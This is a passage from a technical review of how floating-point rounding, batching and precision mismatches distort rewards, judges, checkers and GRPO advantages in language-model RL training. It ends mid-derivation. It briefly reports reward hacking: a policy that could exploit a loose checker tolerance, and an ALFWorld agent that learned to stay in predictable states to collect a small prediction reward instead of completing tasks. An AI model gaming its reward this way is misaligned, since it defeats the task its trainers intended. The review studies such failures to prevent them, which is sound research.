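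The closest controlled evidence comes from text classifiers, which, like reward models, read a whole text once and return scores. For *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 small classifiers and changed one serving condition at a time. In FP32, changing the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons and moved probabilities by less than 0.001 percentage points. In BF16, the largest change in a predicted probability was 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mainly where the top two classes were nearly tied.

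The classifier's design also mattered. Moving from FP32 to BF16 changed no labels in BERT classifiers, which use a separate scoring layer, as reward models usually do. It changed about 1% of labels in classifiers that add up a score over every token.

Padding had a larger effect than batch size, but for a different reason. Servers pad short texts with dummy tokens so that all texts in a batch have the same length. In the GPT-2 classifiers, padding on the left gave the real tokens new position numbers, so the model received a different input. This changed the label in about one in five comparisons. Qwen3's labels did not change, because it represents positions by the distance between tokens. A reward that changes with padding may therefore indicate a position error.

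*Factorized Context Attention* (2026) measured larger typical shifts in a language model's scores for multiple-choice answers. It ran Qwen3-4B on 225 questions, first one at a time and then in batches of eight. The scores moved in steps of 0.125. Batching shifted them by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75, and changed five or six answers, depending on the scoring method. Repeating the batched run on a subset of 11 questions gave identical scores.

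If recomputing a score changes it by at most $\varepsilon$, two scores can swap order only if they start within $2\varepsilon$ of each other. For $\varepsilon = 0.25$, they must start within 0.5 of each other, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry preference of at most 62% for the higher-scored response. A reward model's scores may change by less than 0.25.

The same rule suggests checking for changes by recomputing only the close cases, which takes little compute. When Kasa and colleagues tested this, recomputing 22% of predictions caught all 44 label changes in a held-out sample.

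### Language models as judges

A judge is a language model that reads one or more responses and scores them or picks the best one. Judges often write an explanation first, so a single changed token can alter the reasoning that leads to the verdict.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each on fixed responses at temperature zero and measured the flip rate, the share of pairs of runs that gave different verdicts on the same comparison. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, the flip rate was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini's verdicts were unanimous on most comparisons, but on the others two runs disagreed about 40% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin tosses.

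*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found similar instability in two OpenAI models. Lowering the temperature from one to zero reduced the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

Both studies suggest rounding and batching as likely causes of the remaining variation, but neither isolated them. The judges ran on commercial servers, where the hardware can also change between requests.

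*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested the effect of precision more directly. It ran the same model in BF16, FP16 and FP32, with the same prompts and decoding method, and compared the verdicts on whole episodes. The BF16 verdicts agreed with the FP32 ones in 88.4% of cases, and the FP16 verdicts in 89.6%. Both rates were below the 95% minimum set in advance, so the study ran its experiments in FP32.

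A judge's score can also change because its prompt has changed. Some chat templates insert the current date without showing it to the user. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui et al., 2026) varied only this date for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a general-knowledge test. Across dates, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.78% of the mean, compared with 0.61% across batch sizes and 0.52% across number formats. It therefore makes sense to compare the full prompts before attributing a judge's instability to rounding.

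Averaging hides much of this instability. Ayyagari found the same top models in all ten runs, even though individual verdicts from Gemini changed. Reinforcement learning benefits less from averaging when the judge scores each response only once, because a changed verdict then directly affects that response's advantage.

### Programs that check answers

A checker that compares a final answer with a reference normally returns the same verdict on the same text, but rounding can decide borderline cases. Suppose the reference is 1/3, the final answer is 0.3333, and the checker allows a relative error of 0.0001. The error is exactly 0.0001, so the verdict can depend on how the checker rounds the two sides of the comparison. Two checkers that implement the same rule differently may therefore return different verdicts.

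Differences in the rules themselves are more common. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Esther Xin, 2026) applied four rule-based checkers to 24,998 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model. The strictest checker required an exact text match, and the most lenient accepted equivalent fractions, percentages and decimals. In 0.83% of groups, these two checkers gave at least one response advantages of opposite sign. For the two most similar checkers, the figure was 0.05%.

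These errors do not average out as independent noise would. Responses to the same prompt often write the answer in the same form, so a checker that cannot read that form rejects many of them together. Xin estimated a correlation of 0.53 between the errors in a group. Eight responses then carry as much independent information about checker errors as

$$\frac{8}{1+7\times0.53}\approx1.7$$

responses. Part of the correlation may come from differences in difficulty between prompts. Even so, running the same checker again would return the same errors.

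Rounding matters more when the response is a numerical program. In tasks that train models to write GPU kernels, a checker compares each kernel's output with that of a reference implementation. A correct kernel may add numbers in a different order and round differently, so the checker needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is too tight, the checker rejects correct kernels, and a policy could learn to exploit a tolerance loose enough to accept inaccurate ones.

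### Running time as a reward

Many of these tasks also reward speed. *CUDA-L1* (2025) computes this reward by dividing the reference program's running time by the new program's. Repeated measurements of identical code varied enough to destabilise training, so the system gives each test its own GPU and measures each candidate in 30-minute rounds. It measures unusually large speedups again on a second GPU and accepts them only if the two measurements differ by less than 10%.

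The choice of tests can reduce the noise. A 20-millisecond delay adds 50% to the running time of a 40-millisecond program, but only 0.5% to that of a four-second one. For this reason, *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) recommends tests on which a better algorithm saves much more time than the system's overhead.

Other projects change the reward formula. *Multi-turn RL with Structural and Performance Aware Rewards for CUDA Kernel Generation* (2026) takes the median of five runs, uses the logarithm of the speedup and penalises programs with unstable times. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) uses

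$$r^{\text{perf}}=\min\big(0.375\,(\log_2 s)^2,\;1.5\big)$$

where $s$ is the speedup and is at least 1. If a timing error makes a program look 5% faster than it is, the reward rises by only 0.002 when the true speedup is 1, but by 0.09 when it is 3. The cap takes effect at a speedup of 4, so errors above that point add nothing.

### Why the best score is usually too high

Choosing the highest of several noisy scores introduces an upward bias, even if the noise averages zero, because the highest score is likely to have a positive error. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

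Suppose $K$ candidates are equally good and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation $e$. The highest score then exceeds the true quality by $\kappa_K e$ on average, where $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent standard normal variables. The value of $\kappa_K$ is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.42 for eight and 1.77 for sixteen. If the noise has a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest-scoring of eight equally good candidates appears, on average, 1.4 points better than it is.

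A log of the best score so far can therefore rise like a learning curve even when the candidates are not improving. After ten rounds of eight equally good candidates, the best score would be about 2.4 noise standard deviations above their true quality.

When the candidates do differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true quality has standard deviation $s$, the expected real share of a lead over the group's average is

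$$h^2=\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}$$

If quality and noise have equal variance, on average half of the winner's lead reflects higher quality. Scoring the winner again gives an unbiased estimate of its quality only if the new error is independent of the old one. Rounding errors may not be independent, because rerunning the same batch on the same hardware can reproduce them exactly.

### Selection noise in self-improvement loops

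Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this bias in systems that improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. In each round, a Qwen model received the current instruction and four examples of its mistakes, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a fixed set of 16, 64 or 256 questions and kept one or none. Hu and Tang also scored instructions on 600 questions that the loop never used for selection.

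The main experiment covered two classification tasks, TREC and Banking77, and the mathematics questions of GSM8K. Hu and Tang fixed its hypotheses in advance and ran each condition with eight random seeds. They compared four acceptance rules:

- Greedy acceptance keeps the best new version if it scores higher than the current instruction by any amount.
- McNemar's test looks only at questions where exactly one of the two instructions gives a correct answer, and requires a statistically significant lead.
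- Select-then-confirm chooses the best version on half the questions and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half.
- The Bayes gate uses earlier runs to estimate how much of a measured gain is real, and keeps a version only if its expected gain is positive.

With greedy acceptance, the final instruction scored far better on the small selection sets than on the held-out questions.

| Model and task | Largest share of answers that flipped between runs | Excess score with 16 questions | Excess score with 256 questions |
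|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 0.7% | 17.3 points | 1.4 points |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 1.2% | 13.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 7B, TREC | 1.5% | 16.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 9.8% | 19.6 points | 4.9 points |

The flip rates come from scoring the unchanged starting instruction on the held-out questions in different runs. GSM8K was the most affected, probably because its answers could be up to 320 tokens long, compared with 48 for the classification tasks.

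The main cause of the excess was the small number of questions, which let an instruction score highest by chance. Numerical nondeterminism cannot explain most of the excess, because almost no answers flipped on TREC, yet the excess there was nearly as large as on GSM8K.

On GSM8K, however, nondeterminism added its own noise. At a flip rate of 9.8%, about 59 of the 600 held-out questions would flip. If flips to correct and flips to incorrect were equally likely, the net change would typically be about 8 questions, or 1.3 percentage points. The starting instruction's accuracy ranged from 61.0% to 64.3% across all runs. At the same flip rate, two scorings of one instruction on only 16 questions would typically differ by about 8 percentage points.

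Hu and Tang then scored the starting GSM8K instruction three more times under controlled conditions, with all questions in one batch, and got 62.3%, 63.7% and 63.3%. They also re-scored the final instructions. The average gain per run shifted by 0.7 points, which did not change the study's conclusions.

None of the stricter rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the Bayes gate finished 2.1 points lower on average and select-then-confirm 1.6 points lower, though both differences could be due to chance. McNemar's test finished 7.4 and 12.3 points lower on the two TREC settings, because it also rejected real improvements. More questions helped on TREC but did not clearly help on GSM8K. On TREC, the smaller model's held-out gain under greedy acceptance rose from 13.7 points with 16 questions to 24.2 with 256.

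A follow-up with a newer model shows that selection noise can look like improvement. When loops with 16 questions started from an already good instruction, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first and current instructions on questions that the loop never uses for selection. With 64 such questions, the reported gain was unbiased on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7.

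### Training models to have wider margins

Another approach is to train models to leave a larger gap between the scores of their two most probable tokens, so that a change in batch size is less likely to reverse their order. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) took this approach in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*

The first measurements of the disturbance compared single sequences with batches of 32 in a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. Over 32,640 token positions, the most probable token changed 320 times in BF16, 45 times in FP16 and never in FP32. The typical disturbance was about eight times larger in BF16 than in FP16, matching the difference in spacing between representable numbers. In one BF16 test, batching changed the gap at more than half of positions for most sequence lengths, but at none for sequences of 512 tokens, so a test at a single length could give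 a false impression of stability.

The training loss adds a penalty to the ordinary one:

$$L=L_{\text{CE}}+\lambda\max\big(0,\;m-(\ell^{(1)}-\ell^{(2)})\big)$$

Here $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual next-token prediction loss, $\ell^{(1)}$ and $\ell^{(2)}$ are the two highest scores, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty applies only when the gap is smaller than the margin $m$. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty set $m$ to twice the 99.9th percentile of the measured disturbance.

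On GSM8K, this method produced fewer token flips than ordinary fine-tuning (128 versus 197), and a smaller share of responses changed with batch size (38.1% versus 53.8%). Accuracy was also lower, at 33.1% versus 35.9%. Smaller margins reduced accuracy less but prevented fewer flips. The penalty favours whichever token already ranks first, whether or not it is correct.

The method made flips less frequent, but they still occurred under the same conditions. The remaining flips had a median gap of 0.125, the same as after ordinary fine-tuning, because training does not alter the rounding in the hardware. The benefit was also specific to the training task. A model trained on GSM8K showed no improvement on programming problems, where slightly more of its responses changed with batch size.

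## Nearly equal rewards turned into large advantages

A BF16 rounding step of 0.03 barely changes a reward model's preference, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which can give that step as much weight as a real difference in quality.

### Why the size of a difference cancels

Write the rewards in a group as $r_i=a+d\,u_i$, where $a$ is a common level, $d>0$ is the size of the differences and $u_i$ is their pattern. The mean is then $a+d\bar u$ and the standard deviation is $d\sigma_u$. Ignoring the small constant in the denominator, the advantage is

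$$A_i=\frac{(a+d\,u_i)-(a+d\,\bar u)}{d\,\sigma_u}=\frac{u_i-\bar u}{\sigma_u}$$

Both $a$ and $d$ cancel, so only the pattern matters.

Suppose seven of eight responses have the same reward and the eighth scores higher by $d$. The high reward is $7d/8$ above the mean and the others are $d/8$ below it. Training libraries commonly use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squares by $G-1$, here 7:

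$$\sigma_r=\sqrt{\frac{(7d/8)^2+7\,(d/8)^2}{7}}=\frac{d}{\sqrt 8}\approx 0.354\,d$$

The advantages are therefore +2.47 for the high response and −0.35 for the others, whatever the value of $d$. (Dividing by $G$ instead would give +2.65 and −0.38.) A group with one correct answer and seven wrong ones, where $d=1$, has the same advantages.

In a group of eight, 2.47 is also the largest advantage a response can receive. For a group of $G$ responses, the limit is $(G-1)/\sqrt G$, which rises with group size.

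### What the constant in the denominator does

The constant $\delta$ restores some dependence on size. In the same example, the high response's advantage becomes

$$A_{\text{high}}=\frac{0.875\,d}{0.354\,d+\delta}\approx 2.47\;\frac{d}{d+2.83\,\delta}$$

The advantage is half its full value when $d$ is 2.83 times the constant. As $d$ increases from far below that point to far above it, the advantage rises from almost zero to nearly its full value.

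| Difference between the rewards | $\delta=10^{-4}$ | $\delta=10^{-6}$ | $\delta=10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One FP32 spacing at 1 (1.2 × 10⁻⁷) | 0.001 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| One BF16 spacing between 4 and 8 (0.03125) | 2.45 | 2.47 | 2.47 |
| Correct versus wrong (1) | 2.47 | 2.47 | 2.47 |

The usual constants therefore protect reasonably well against a single FP32 rounding near 1, but not against rounding in BF16 scores. The training library verl uses 10⁻⁶ by default. Even with 10⁻⁴, a reward difference of one BF16 step produces 99% of the advantage that a correct answer would get.

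The protection also depends on the scale of the rewards, because $\delta$ is an absolute number. Near 100, the FP32 spacing is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. With $\delta$ = 10⁻⁶, a difference of one spacing then gives an advantage of 1.8, compared with 0.1 for rewards near 1. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 can therefore weaken the protection.

### Filters for groups with no variance

If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards such groups and samples more prompts to replace them. Equal rewards are common when each reward is either 0 or 1. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability $p$, all $G$ responses in the group get the same reward with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) applied this formula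 to 215,608 mathematics problems with known success rates and estimated that 44% of groups of eight would have equal rewards.

Many tools identify groups with equal rewards by checking whether the standard deviation is exactly zero. NVIDIA's *An in-depth Walkthrough of DAPO in NeMo RL* describes a filter that keeps groups with a standard deviation above 0, and verl-omni's *Training Metrics* defines a statistic that counts groups with a standard deviation of exactly 0. This check works for 0/1 rewards but can fail for other floating-point rewards.

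The rewards in a group may differ only by rounding, for instance because the reward model scored identical responses in different batches. Their standard deviation is then positive, so the group passes a filter that removes groups with zero standard deviation. Dividing by this small standard deviation then enlarges the difference.

Computing the standard deviation can introduce an error even when the rewards are identical. If three responses each receive a reward of 0.1, adding the rewards in Python's standard 64-bit arithmetic gives 0.30000000000000004. Dividing by 3 gives a mean of 0.10000000000000002, slightly above each reward. Code that subtracts this mean finds a standard deviation of about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁷, so the group passes a test for a standard deviation greater than zero. Dividing by this standard deviation would give all three responses an advantage of −1. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶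 to the divisor makes the advantages negligible, but the group still takes up space in the batch. Checking whether the largest reward equals the smallest avoids this error, but it does not help when the rewards themselves differ by rounding.

A tolerance helps only if it is larger than the error. The modified trainer in NVlabs' *GDPO* tests for a zero standard deviation with PyTorch's `isclose` function, whose default absolute tolerance is 10⁻⁸. This test would catch the 64-bit example but miss a group of eight with seven rewards of 1 and one reward one FP32 spacing higher, because that group's standard deviation is 4.2 × 10⁻⁸.

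As a related safeguard, NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo* skips the division when the standard deviation is exactly zero "to prevent numerical instability". The documentation links this case to a leave-one-out baseline, which compares each response with the average of the others. If the standard deviation also left out the response being scored, one correct answer among seven wrong ones would have an advantage of 1 before division and a standard deviation of 0. Adding a constant of 10⁻⁶ to the standard deviation and then dividing would turn the advantage into one million. Skipping the division prevents this. But if one response scored 0 and the other seven scored 1 apart from a single FP32 rounding difference, the standard deviation would not be exactly zero, so the division would go ahead and give an advantage of about −960,000.

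The documentation for these tools shows that developers anticipated division by zero more often than division by a number close to zero, but it does not describe a training run that failed because of such a rounding difference.

The DAPO settings in nano-verl's *Recipe* can avoid the problem by filtering groups on accuracy instead of total reward. A group of eight wrong answers then has zero variance even if a length or format term makes the total rewards differ slightly. If the filter used total reward, that small term would give many unanimous groups full-sized advantages.

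### Noise in learned reward scores

Most experiments on small reward differences have studied noisy graders, learned reward models or deliberately added reward terms. They show how training responds to such differences, but not how often rounding causes them.

Reward models are the closest case, because their scores are continuous and contain error. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang et al., 2025) writes each reward as $r_i=f_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $f_i$ is the true quality and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise with variance $\tau^2$. The reward variance within a group is then roughly $\operatorname{Var}(f)+\tau^2$. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales this variance to 1, so when the responses are nearly equal in quality, most of the advantage is noise.

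They tested this by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 user prompts, with a separate reward model scoring eight responses to each. Removing the division raised the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%. On the creative-writing prompts of Arena-Hard, the win rate rose from 61.1% to 68.1%, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly. The division made little difference on mathematics problems with deterministic 0/1 rewards, as expected under the noise explanation.

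The experiment did not separate rounding from the reward model's other errors, which are probably much larger. Removing the division also changes the size of the updates and the weight of each prompt, so the gain may not come entirely from reduced noise.

Near-ties may become more common as training proceeds. In the same experiments, ordinary GRPO reduced the average number of distinct responses on NoveltyBench, a diversity test, from 5.28 to 2.08. Similar responses tend to have similar true quality, so noise accounts for a larger share of the variance in their rewards.

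### Flipped verdicts

A grader that returns only 0 or 1 can produce large false differences between responses. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) calls a group "spurious-variance" if all its responses are correct but the grader rejects some of them by mistake. If the grader rejects one of eight, that response receives an advantage of −2.47 and the other seven receive +0.35. Training then penalises the rejected response as strongly as if it were the only wrong one in the group.

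If the grader rejects each correct response independently with probability $q$, the chance that an all-correct group gets mixed verdicts is

$$P=1-(1-q)^G-q^G$$

For groups of eight, this is 15% at $q=0.02$, 34% at $q=0.05$ and 57% at $q=0.10$. Occasional grading errors can therefore affect a large share of the groups from prompts the model has already mastered.

The effect on learning was much harder to detect. Sakib trained a 2-billion-parameter agent to use simulated office tools, with a grader that rejected 10% of correct results. Each response had its own random error in one set of runs, while all the responses in a group shared the same error in the other. With shared errors, the grader accepts or rejects all the correct responses in a group together, which eliminates spurious-variance groups. Gradient variance, measured on saved models, was 21% to 30% lower with shared errors. But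 the average validation score over training differed by only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033.

The experiment had only three runs per condition, so it could have missed a modest benefit. It still suggests that training can tolerate many false advantages if the errors are random and the model also receives plenty of correct feedback. One reason is that, in the policy-gradient formula without division by the standard deviation, errors unrelated to the text of the response push the weights in different directions and average out. Dividing by the standard deviation can change the average update, because the standard deviation depends on the same noisy rewards.

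### A small reward that took over training

A small reward difference is more dangerous when the policy can control it. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), Wang trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. The model earned 10 points for success. It also predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction score at each step. Over an episode, these extra rewards could add or subtract at most 0.1 points, or 1% of the reward for success.

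When every attempt in a group failed, all got the same success reward, so their rewards differed only in the prediction reward and a small penalty for invalid actions. When the prediction reward dominated, its coefficient cancelled, just as $d$ does in the derivation above. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. In all three runs, the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 and the final success rate was at most 1%. These advantages exceed 2.47 because the software normalised all the steps in a group together, up to 200 values at once.

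The trained model had learned to stay in predictable situations. Its predictions became perfect, its episodes ran to the maximum length of 50 steps, and it stopped completing tasks. As failures became more common, more groups had no successes, which gave the prediction reward more influence. The name "dark room" comes from an old puzzle about why an agent that tries to avoid surprise does not stay in a dark room.

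Wang then removed parts of the mechanism to find the cause:

| Training method | Final success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO, no prediction reward | 49.5% |
| Prediction reward, with division | 1.0% |
| Prediction reward, without division | 51.6% |
| Prediction reward, with division, dropping groups in which every attempt failed | 39.6% |
| Random reward with the same variance, with division | 23.4% |

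Most of these results come from a single run, but the gap between 1.0% and 51.6% is far larger than the measurement error and is strong evidence that the division was necessary for the collapse. When Wang switched the division off 70 steps after a run had collapsed, the success rate remained zero at all 11 later checks.

The random reward better indicates what rounding error would do, because the policy could not control it. Success fell by about 26 points, but not to zero. Rounding error unrelated to the response would more likely cause this kind of damage, although random rewards can sometimes appear to improve a model. A much smaller random reward would probably have mattered less here, because the penalty for invalid actions would have dominated the standard deviation.

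In a recommendation system, the small reward differences that caused trouble came from disagreement between people. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, trained models to recommend titles in reply to Reddit requests. One version rewarded each title by the share of human responders who had named it. If only one generated list contained a title named by one of 40 people, the division could give that title the same advantage as one named by all 40. One Llama run diverged after about 850 steps, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47. Another model trained normally with controls on response length, so this amplification is a worst case rather than the usual outcome.

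### How reward variance limits the gradient

Without the division, a group with nearly equal rewards has little influence. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, express this as a bound on the task gradient $g(x)$ for a prompt $x$:

$$\|g(x)\|\le C\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)}$$

Here $\operatorname{Var}(R\mid x)$ is the variance of the rewards for that prompt and $C$ depends on the gradients of the log-probabilities. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product to at most the product of the two factors' typical sizes. One factor is the advantage. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, the advantage's typical size equals the standard deviation of the rewards. If the trainer also divides by the standard deviation, the typical size is about 1 for every group with appreciable variance, so the bound no longer shrinks as the rewards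 get closer together.

*RAGEN-2* also sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal groups and measured the gradients in each. The task gradient grew with the variance, while the gradient from the regularisation terms, which keep the policy varied and close to a reference model, stayed about the same. The paper is inconsistent about the lowest-variance prompts, describing their task gradients as nearly vanishing in one place and as substantial but almost useless in another.

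The noise in this study came from random sampling and the environment. The paper argues that prompts with low reward variance let noise and regularisation dominate, until the model's reasoning looks varied but hardly depends on the question. The proposed remedy is to rank prompts by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones until they account for a chosen share of the total variance. This improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and coding.

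However, high variance does not guarantee a useful signal. Sakib's group with one false rejection has the same variance as a group with one real mistake, so this filter cannot distinguish them. It is better suited to rounding errors, which usually create only small false differences.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct fix for the scaling problem is to remove the division by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") does. verl offers this as a setting. A reward difference of 0.03125 then produces advantages 1/32 as large as those from a difference of 1. A consistent error still pushes the policy in the same direction at every step, but much more weakly.

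Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives GRPO's difficulty bias, not rounding, as the reason to use this setting. Without the division, hard prompts get less weight. For 0/1 rewards, Bay and Yearick show that the update is proportional to $\sigma_r$ with division and to $\sigma_r^2$ without it, if the directions for correct and wrong responses stay the same. A group with one correct answer in eight therefore has 66% of the weight of an evenly split group with division (GRPO) and 44% without it (Dr. GRPO). In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts, while Dr. GRPO stalled.

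Without division by the standard deviation, update sizes also depend on the reward scale, as Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* warns. The Adam optimiser largely compensates for a constant change in scale, but not for differences in scale between prompts in the same batch. A prompt whose rewards range from −20 to 20 can outweigh many whose rewards range from 0 to 1.

Batch-level scaling is a compromise in which the trainer subtracts each group's own mean but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch. If that standard deviation is 1, a response whose reward is 0.03125 above the rest of its group gets an advantage of only 0.027. The drawback is that each group's advantages depend on the other prompts in the batch, so a few groups with very large reward differences can shrink the advantages in the others. If almost every group in the batch is nearly tied, small differences are amplified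 again.

The evidence on which kind of scaling works better is mixed. Li, Jiang and colleagues compared group and batch scaling in ten pairings of a model and a dataset, using 0/1 rewards. Group scaling gave better recommendations in six pairings and batch scaling in four, and the largest difference was 1.2 percentage points. With 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation varies by a factor of only 1.51 among groups that contain both rewards, so batch scaling has little amplification to prevent.

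Another option is to drop groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below a threshold. ModelScope's `trinity.algorithm.advantage_fn.grpo_advantage` module has an optional setting for this, which is off by default. A sensible way to set the threshold would be to score the same responses several times under different server loads and measure how much the rewards vary. The threshold would also discard real differences as small as that variation, and dropping groups leaves less data. In Wang's experiment, dropping the groups without a success excluded 23% to 77% of the samples at each step, and the final success rate stayed about 10 points below ordinary GRPO.

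Raising $\delta$ has a similar effect without a sharp cutoff. With $\delta=0.1$, the high-reward response in the BF16 example gets an advantage of 0.25 instead of 2.45, while a correct answer among seven wrong ones still gets 1.93. The right $\delta$ depends on the reward scale, and a larger $\delta$ also shrinks the advantages that come from small but real reward differences.

Rounding rewards to a coarser grid turns most near-ties into exact ties. If repeated scoring changes a reward by about 0.03, differences of that size mean little, and the trainer could round to steps of 0.25. Steps of 0.25 have an advantage over steps of 0.1 because binary formats store multiples of 0.25 exactly, so the mean of equal rewards is also exact at ordinary reward sizes.

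But, as with BF16 scores, rewards on opposite sides of a rounding boundary end up a full step apart. This happens in about one in eight groups whose rewards span 0.03125. GRPO's division would then give those groups full-sized advantages, so the coarser grid makes the error less frequent but no smaller. Using the grid without dividing the advantages avoids this amplification, but the grid still discards finer differences between rewards that may have been accurate.

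## Rounding error mistaken for policy change: the Hugging Face experiment

Even when the rewards are exact, rounding can disrupt training by changing the probability ratio that determines which tokens are clipped. Hugging Face discovered this while testing a new asynchronous GRPO trainer for TRL, its open-source reinforcement learning library. The sampler kept generating responses while the trainer updated the weights, so a response could come from weights several updates old.

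The test task was deliberately easy. The reward for each response was the negative of its token count, so the best policy was to stop immediately and score −1. Token counts are whole numbers, so rounding could not affect the reward. Hugging Face expected any working method to solve the task within a few steps. But with the trainer in FP32, the sampler in BF16 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model, Qwen3-0.6B, still had an average reward of around −100 after 100 steps.

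### Which settings learned

Hugging Face then varied the number formats and the learning rate.

| Trainer's stored weights | Trainer's arithmetic | Sampler | Learning rate | Learned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| FP32 | FP32 | FP32 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |
| FP32 | FP32 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁶ | No |
| BF16 | BF16 | BF16 | 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
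| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | Yes |

The second row shows the original failure. Changing either the trainer's arithmetic to BF16 or the sampler's to FP32 fixed it, so the problem came from combining the two formats, not from either one alone.

Hugging Face says that runs fail whenever the two programs use different precision and the learning rate is too small to overcome the difference. The fifth row is an exception, because that run failed even though both programs used BF16. It had no FP32 master weights, and most updates were too small to change a weight stored in BF16. Hugging Face treats this failure as a separate problem.

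Repeating the experiment with TRL's older, synchronous trainer gave similar results, so asynchronous generation was not the cause. However, the repeat is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because Hugging Face does not report whether it used the trainer's default settings. According to Hugging Face's documentation, the trainer by default makes one update per batch, which reduces the clipped loss to the unclipped one, and corrects for the mismatch with a separate importance weight.

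### Separating policy change from the precision gap

Because the new trainer took the ratio's denominator from the sampler, the ratio mixed policy change with the difference between FP32 and BF16 arithmetic. To separate the two, Hugging Face ran the current weights a second time on the same batch, in BF16 and without computing gradients. This gives an intermediate value that splits the logarithm of the ratio into two parts:

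$$\log\rho_t=\underbrace{\log\pi^{\text{BF16}}_{\text{new}}(y_t)-\log\pi^{\text{sampler}}_{\text{old}}(y_t)}_{\alpha_t}+\underbrace{\log\pi^{\text{FP32}}_{\text{new}}(y_t)-\log\pi^{\text{BF16}}_{\text{new}}(y_t)}_{\beta_t}$$

"New" refers to the trainer's current weights and "old" to the weights the sampler used. The first part, $\alpha_t$, compares new and old weights in the same number format, so it mainly measures policy change. The second part, $\beta_t$, is the precision gap, which compares two formats at the same weights.

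Suppose the sampler recorded a log-probability of −1.00 for a token. The second BF16 pass also gives −1.00, but the FP32 trainer gives −0.75. Then $\alpha_t$ is 0 and $\beta_t$ is 0.25. The policy has not changed on this token, but the ratio is $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.28.

The separation is imperfect because the sampler and the trainer use different kernels, and $\alpha_t$ includes the effect of that difference even when both programs use BF16. In the run with a BF16 trainer, the measured gap was exactly zero at all 100 steps, but only because the second pass repeated the trainer's own computation, so the result is not evidence that the trainer's results matched the sampler's.

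*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) makes the split at a different point, using the trainer's log-probabilities at the sampler's old weights. This puts all the numerical differences in one part and all the policy change in the other. Hugging Face's asynchronous trainer could not do this because it no longer had the old weights when it needed them.

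### The first hypothesis: distorted advantages

Hugging Face first suspected that the gap was distorting the advantages. If no token is clipped, each token's gradient is proportional to

$$A_t\,e^{\alpha_t+\beta_t}=\big(A_t\,e^{\beta_t}\big)\,e^{\alpha_t}$$

so the gap has the same effect as multiplying the advantage by $e^{\beta_t}$. A gap of +0.15 increases the advantage by 16%, and a gap of −0.15 reduces it by 14%. If positive gaps tend to occur on tokens with positive advantages, training reinforces good responses too much and suppresses bad ones too little.

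Several measurements seemed to support this idea. The gap was larger than $\alpha_t$ in the first three steps, and it grew during training. In a diagnostic run with the failing settings, its standard deviation rose from 0.043 at the start to 0.244 at step 50, and the share of tokens whose ratio was wrong by more than 10% rose from 1.7% to 25.9%. The correlation between the gap and the advantage was positive, as the hypothesis required, but weak, rising from 0.002 to 0.069.

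The gap was also much larger for some tokens than for others. For small errors $\delta z_v$ in the scores, the error in a token's log-probability is approximately

$$\delta\log\pi(a)\approx\delta z_a-\sum_v\pi(v)\,\delta z_v$$

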